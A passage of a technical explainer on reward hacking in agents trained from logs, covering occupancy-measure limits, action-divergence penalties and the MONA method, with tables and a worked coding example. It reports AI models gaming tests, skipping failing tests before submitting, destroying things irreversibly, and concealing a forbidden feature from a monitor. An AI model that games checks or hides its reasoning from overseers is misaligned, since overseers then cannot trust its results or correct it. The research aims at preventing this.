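A sensible grader of coding sessions might break this rule by giving some credit to an agent that skips a test and then hands the work to a person, but none to one that skips a test and submits. Handing off is then better than submitting if the agent skipped the test, but worse if somebody else did. A single value for S can't represent both cases, so the learner needs a state that records who skipped the test.

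### Reward hacking after training on logs

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training on logged or filtered sessions can lead to reward hacking and related behaviour, but they point to causes other than stitching. The simplest is that the model imitates hacks in the log. Filtered imitation, which trains a model on attempts that passed, allows this because it also keeps any attempt that passed by cheating. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, ran a model ten times on each task and trained it on the 6,548 attempts that passed.

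*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that defines the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. The proxy reward is whether the check passes, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks.

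After imitating this data, the models still almost never hacked. Online reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B reached a rate of over 96%, although it had not learned to hack when trained online without the imitation stage. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the imitation data, the rate stayed near zero throughout the same online training, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking.

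Poor filtering can also make a model worse at the real task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tested several ways of removing hacked solutions before imitation training. True accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.9% with random selection and to 15.4% with one existing detector.

These tasks involve a single response, so there are no sessions to stitch. The remedy that worked for them wouldn't work against a stitched exploit, because the log has no hacked session to remove.

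Filtering whole sessions happens to protect against the skipped test because it discards every skip. Methods that keep useful steps from failed sessions lose that protection. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each step of a failed coding session, then trains the agent only on the accepted steps. This raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when failed sessions were discarded. If such a judge accepted a skip because the agent went on to hand over the work, both halves of the exploit would be in the training data. An imitator given only the current files could then combine them.

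A network can also generalise towards hacking from data that contains no hacks. The LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, then kept only the honest solutions. After training on these solutions without the prompt, the model hacked more often than before. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The model had apparently learned to think about passing tests and then acted on it. The experiment used no value estimates or backups, and each problem again took a single response.

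Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect with tool use. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, had it carry out harmless tasks, and removed every session that mentioned deletion or a related action. A student model trained on the rest irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of multi-step test episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The tasks didn't reward deletion, so this isn't reward hacking, but it shows that a model can take a harmful action after training on a log that never contains it, without any stitching.

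The terse style of the teacher's sessions might have caused some of the change. As a control, Dang and colleagues trained another student on sessions in the same format from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. That student destroyed something in 11.2% of episodes, so style does not explain most of the effect.

### An experiment to isolate stitching

No published experiment appears to isolate stitching as the cause of reward hacking. A two-step version of the arithmetic puzzle would be a good setting for such an experiment, because its true reward is exact and easy to compute.

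Half of the logged sessions would start with a hard puzzle. In most of these, the agent would try to solve it, with mixed results. In the rest, the agent would change the target to an easy one, hand the file to a person and score 0. The other half of the sessions would start with files identical to the changed ones, but here the user would have set the easy target. The agents in these sessions would solve the puzzle, submit the answer and score 1. No agent would both change the target and submit an answer in the same session.

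The exploit would be to change the target, solve the easy puzzle and submit. It passes the check and fails the original puzzle. The researcher would train the same model in several ways and count how often it does this:

| Training | Files shared between the two kinds of session | What the agent and its value network see | Expected result if stitching is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Yes | Current files | Frequent |
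| Monte Carlo values | Yes | Current files | Almost never |
| Plain imitation | Yes | Current files | Occasional, from accidental joins |
| Backups | No | Current files | Rare |
| Backups | Yes | Full history | Rare, unless the network learns to ignore who changed the target |

Comparing backups with Monte Carlo values, as Bai and colleagues did for their phone agent, would use the same log and model for both. The version without shared files would keep the same number of each action and use easy puzzles that the first group of agents never produced. If the exploit were just as common in that version, the network would be generalising from similar puzzles without needing an exact join.

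Each version would need many training runs, because a difference between single runs could come from the random seed alone. In one of Dang and colleagues' single-step tests, three runs that differed only in their seed led to a destructive action in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials.

The researcher should also record the value that was predicted during training for changing the target and compare it with the score the agent receives. The researcher could then test for phantoms with a second grader that reads the whole session and rejects any changed target. Regrading the log with this grader would leave every score the same, so the agent trained on backups should change the target as often as before and fail.

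## Limits on visited states and whole trajectories

A per-step limit compares what two policies do in a state, but not how often they reach it. A limit on the occupancy measure compares both. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that an occupancy limit can stop an agent from losing true reward while it pursues a flawed proxy, and that limits on actions alone cannot guarantee this.

### A bound on lost true reward

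In their definition of reward hacking, the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, and a policy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The agent that skips a failing test and then submits fits this definition. If all 600 logged submissions from S were sound, 76% of the sessions in the log ended well, but only 60% of the stitched policy's sessions would end well.

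A learned reward meets the correlation requirement if it is accurate on ordinary behaviour. For example, if its mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The true gain is the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. The proxy gain is the same quantity for the proxy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

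χ² = [ sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ_π(s, a)² / μ_β(s, a) ] − 1

Here μ_π(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_β(s, a) is the base policy's share. The divergence is large if the new policy spends much of its time on state-action pairs where the base policy spends little. If the new policy visits a pair that the base policy never visits, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

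If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the deduction is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.8 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can move the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

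The bound guarantees less true gain for poor proxies, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². When χ² is 1, the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.5 if r is 0.8 and at most 0.21 if r is 0.4.

To use the bound, a developer trains the agent to maximise

average proxy reward − λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A better correlation allows a smaller penalty. Staying with the base policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy under this objective cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy.

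For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one task where some policy improves both rewards without leaving familiar states, yet no policy raises the bound above zero, and another where maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. So we can't tell from the theory alone how useful the limit is.

### Why limits on actions give no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action distributions cannot give this protection in general. This holds for KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and a wide family of related measures, no matter how the developer scales the penalty.

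Their counterexample has a good state, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and a bad state, where these are reversed. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. The agent usually starts in the good state or one of those other two, and it can move from the good state to the bad one but never back. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that makes this move with a probability of 1% at each step divides its discounted time equally between the good and bad states. A new policy that makes the move with a probability of 2% is in the bad state for two thirds of that time.

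The proxy reward rises and the true reward falls, although the KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats. In longer tasks, an even smaller change in the action probabilities has the same effect, so for any penalty on actions, the proxy gain outweighs the penalty in some sufficiently long task.

Their simulation of diabetes treatment shows the same problem in a more realistic task. The proxy reward is higher when less is spent on insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy limit penalises this drift directly, because those glucose levels are rare under the base policy.

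### Tests of both limits

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in this task and three others. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed. In pandemic policy, the proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause. In a small gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The scores below are median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

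| Task | Base policy | No limit | Best action limit | Best occupancy limit | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the best action limit only kept the agent near the base policy, while the occupancy limit closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy limit closed only 21% of the gap. In traffic control, it was only slightly better than the action limits, and a chi-squared limit on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either action limit.

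Each result uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer with only the proxy could not identify that weight, and the formula for λ doesn't help because r also depends on the true reward. Occupancy limits worked over a wider range of weights, though, so a poor guess would matter less.

The agents trained online. In each round, the algorithm runs both policies and trains a discriminator network to tell which policy produced each state-action pair. The discriminator's output estimates the log-ratio between the two occupancy measures, and the algorithm uses it to subtract a penalty from the reward. An offline learner could get the base policy's visits from the log. The agent's own visits are harder to obtain, because this requires running the agent or predicting where it would go, and such predictions are least reliable after a join. Laidlaw and colleagues left the use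 of offline methods against reward hacking to future work.

### When the two limits are the same

In chat training with one reply per prompt, the two kinds of limit are the same, because the prompts come from the same collection whichever model answers and only the reply can differ. The language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues used this setup, so it could compare only divergences, not the two kinds of limit. The true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a limit. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

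For KL divergence, the two limits are also the same when each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for text that the model writes alone, where only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. They expected the limits to differ once agents trained on multi-turn conversations or with tools.

A KL limit on occupancy adds to a limit on per-step divergences only if the state leaves out part of the history. If the state is the full history, including every tool result, the environment's probabilities cancel as they do for whole trajectories, and the KL divergence between the histories that two policies visit is a discounted sum of the per-step divergences.

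A chi-squared limit differs even over full histories, because it averages the product of the per-step ratios. If each step multiplies the average ratio by 1.1, the average reaches about 117 after fifty steps. A chi-squared penalty on full histories may therefore be too severe for long tasks.

### When no penalty weight works

A good policy may differ from the base policy as much as a hacking policy does. In that case, a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack can also prevent the improvement. Opryshko and colleagues tested for this in four gridworlds.

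In each world, the researchers trained three policies. The safe policy learned in a version of the world with no opportunity to hack, then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the proxy reward, and the good policy learned from the true reward. The researchers scored each policy by its proxy reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the safe policy, then checked whether any positive λ ranked the good policy above the other two. They converted the learned values into action probabilities with either a softmax or an ε-greedy rule that chooses at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the best action.

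The table gives the share of ten runs in which some weight worked:

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Some weight worked in only 42 of these 160 cases, and different runs might need different weights. In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no weight worked in any run.

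The test ranks three fixed policies, whereas real training could settle on something between them. A failure means that the penalty cannot make the good policy the best of the three. The agent would not necessarily hack, though, since a heavy penalty would keep it near the safe policy.

Both groups used a tomato-watering world but got different results. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents under the penalty, starting from a base policy they had built for the task. Opryshko and colleagues took their safe policy from a world without the misleading bucket, and such policies transferred imperfectly. An occupancy limit therefore seems to work best when the base policy already visits most of the states a better policy would need.

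### The skipped test under an occupancy limit

The 1,000 sessions in the coding log contain 1,080 visits, because 80 sessions pass through both F and S. The stitched policy makes 1,400 visits in 1,000 sessions with the same starting states, because it skips the test and then submits in all 400 sessions that start in F.

| State and action | Visits in the log | Visits by the stitched policy | Share in the log | Share for the stitched policy | Squared stitched share ÷ log share |
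|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, repair | 320 | 0 | 29.6% | 0% | 0 |
| F, skip | 80 | 400 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 1.102 |
| S, submit | 600 | 1,000 | 55.6% | 71.4% | 0.918 |
| S, hand over | 80 | 0 | 7.4% | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.02, so χ² is 1.02. The divergence is moderate because the stitched policy uses only pairs that are common in the log. The change would count for little under a limit on states alone, because the share of visits to S rises only from 63% to 71%, which gives a χ² of 0.03.

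If states are full histories, submitting after the agent's own skip is a separate state-action pair. This pair makes up 28.6% of the stitched policy's visits but never appears in the log, so the χ² divergence of the policy's visits from the log's is infinite.

The theorem's guarantee does not apply when the state is S, because the theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and action. Suppose every passing repair in the log was genuine, every submission from S was sound, and a handover earns nothing under either the proxy or the true reward. The two rewards then agree on every logged step, so r appears to be 1 and the formula gives a penalty weight of zero. But the true value of submitting from S also depends on who skipped the test and why, and S does not include that information.

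The test Opryshko and colleagues used shows whether a larger weight would help. The last column below uses the history-based reference policy from earlier, which assigns a probability of 1 in 82, instead of zero, to submitting after a skip.

| Policy | Proxy score per session | Sessions that end well | √χ² with S as the state | √χ² with full histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | 0.76 | 76% | 0 | 0 |
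| Always repair | 0.80 | 80% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Skip and submit | 1.00 | 60% | 1.01 | 9.5 |

Repairing beats the logged behaviour only if the gain of 0.04 exceeds the penalty of 0.43λ, so λ must be below 0.04/0.43, or 0.09. When the state is S, repairing beats the exploit only if λ exceeds 0.20/(1.01 − 0.43), or about 0.35. No weight meets both conditions. With full histories, λ only has to exceed 0.20/(9.5 − 0.43), or 0.022, so any weight between 0.022 and 0.09 ranks repairing highest.

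The choice of state therefore matters as much for occupancy limits as for per-step limits. In practice, the discriminator's input defines the state. A discriminator given only the current files will detect little unusual in the exploit, whereas one given the whole session can detect that the agent skipped the test and submitted.

### Other remedies for the same exploit

Other remedies also block the exploit only under certain conditions, and they have different costs.

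| Remedy | Effect on skipping and submitting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence budget for the whole session | Makes it less frequent | Less improvement in long tasks |
| Reference policy that reads the full history | Makes it expensive | Useful joins become expensive too |
| Grader that reads whole transcripts | Prevents it if the grader scores new sessions | The developer must run the agent |
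| One round of improvement | Prevents it if values are session averages | Weaker agents |
| Overseer who approves each action | Prevents it if the overseer rejects the skip | No strategies the overseer fails to understand |

A budget for the whole session counts the skip and the submission together, but in the coding example the two add little to the total. Always repairing in F requires a budget of 0.22 nats. If the reference policy is conditioned only on S, that budget still lets the agent skip and submit in at most 47% of the sessions that start in F. If the reference policy is conditioned on the full history, the maximum is 8.5%. The budget therefore works much better with a history-aware reference than without one.

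A reference policy that reads the full history assigns low probability to every unfamiliar combination, whether harmful or useful. Suppose one logged agent found the cause of a fault but never fixed it, and another fixed the same fault after a colleague had identified it. Joining their work would be an improvement, yet the reference policy might give it as low a probability as submitting after a skip. A pessimistic reference policy that asks for help could send such cases to a person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, and that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

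A transcript grader can distinguish harmful joins from useful ones, but only by scoring new sessions, so training is no longer fully offline. An agent may also find ways to evade a grader, even one that reads everything the agent writes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

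With ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, but the decisions still depended on nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's, and this affected the decision. The monitor may not have caused the concealment. When the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

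One-step improvement avoids the exploit if the learner averages the final scores of whole sessions, but not if it uses backups. Giving up backups can make an agent perform worse, as it did for the phone agent that Bai and colleagues trained.

### Short horizons with approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to plan ahead without passing later rewards back to earlier actions. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In each state, the agent chooses the action that maximises

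immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an agent's action will be later. The overseer may be a person or a model, but must not base the forecast on what happened after the action. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile.

MONA targets hacks that require at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself, such as skipping the test and then submitting. The later score for submitting cannot raise the value of skipping, so the agent skips the test only if the overseer approves. An overseer who expects the agent to repair faults would have no reason to approve, even if they had not thought of this exploit.

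Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA online in three settings. In the loan task, it reached about the highest score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured validity and correctness, but not whether they checked the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but did not count the code's later score toward the reward for writing the tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

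These two tasks have only two steps each. To test longer sequences, the researchers used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code and confirmed the contrast between ordinary training and MONA from the original team's released results for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with exact approval led to hacking in 0.0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

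Exact approval used the known values of a policy that behaves as intended, but real developers don't have those values. Heath replaced it with classifiers that predicted whether a step belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so too little training may explain the low success rate. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer cannot recognise hacking.

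MONA keeps its advantage only if the approval values come from a suitable source. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA amounts to one round of improvement over that expert. In the coding example, a developer could instead use the pooled value of S from the log as the approval for skipping the test. That approval would be 0.88, compared with an expected reward of 0.5 for a repair, so the agent would skip the test.

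A similar failure occurred in the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and this influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Approval that depends on outcomes, even outcomes produced by a different model, can therefore reintroduce the hack.

The length of the horizon matters too. A developer can let the agent optimise its rewards over the next few steps before approval takes over. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval but eventually led the agent to block the camera. The coding exploit takes only two actions, so an agent that optimises over both would find it.

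An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

It also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer partly decides what counts as one step. If a coding agent can put several commands into a script, it can skip the test and submit its work in a single action. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for this agent could mean approving each command separately.
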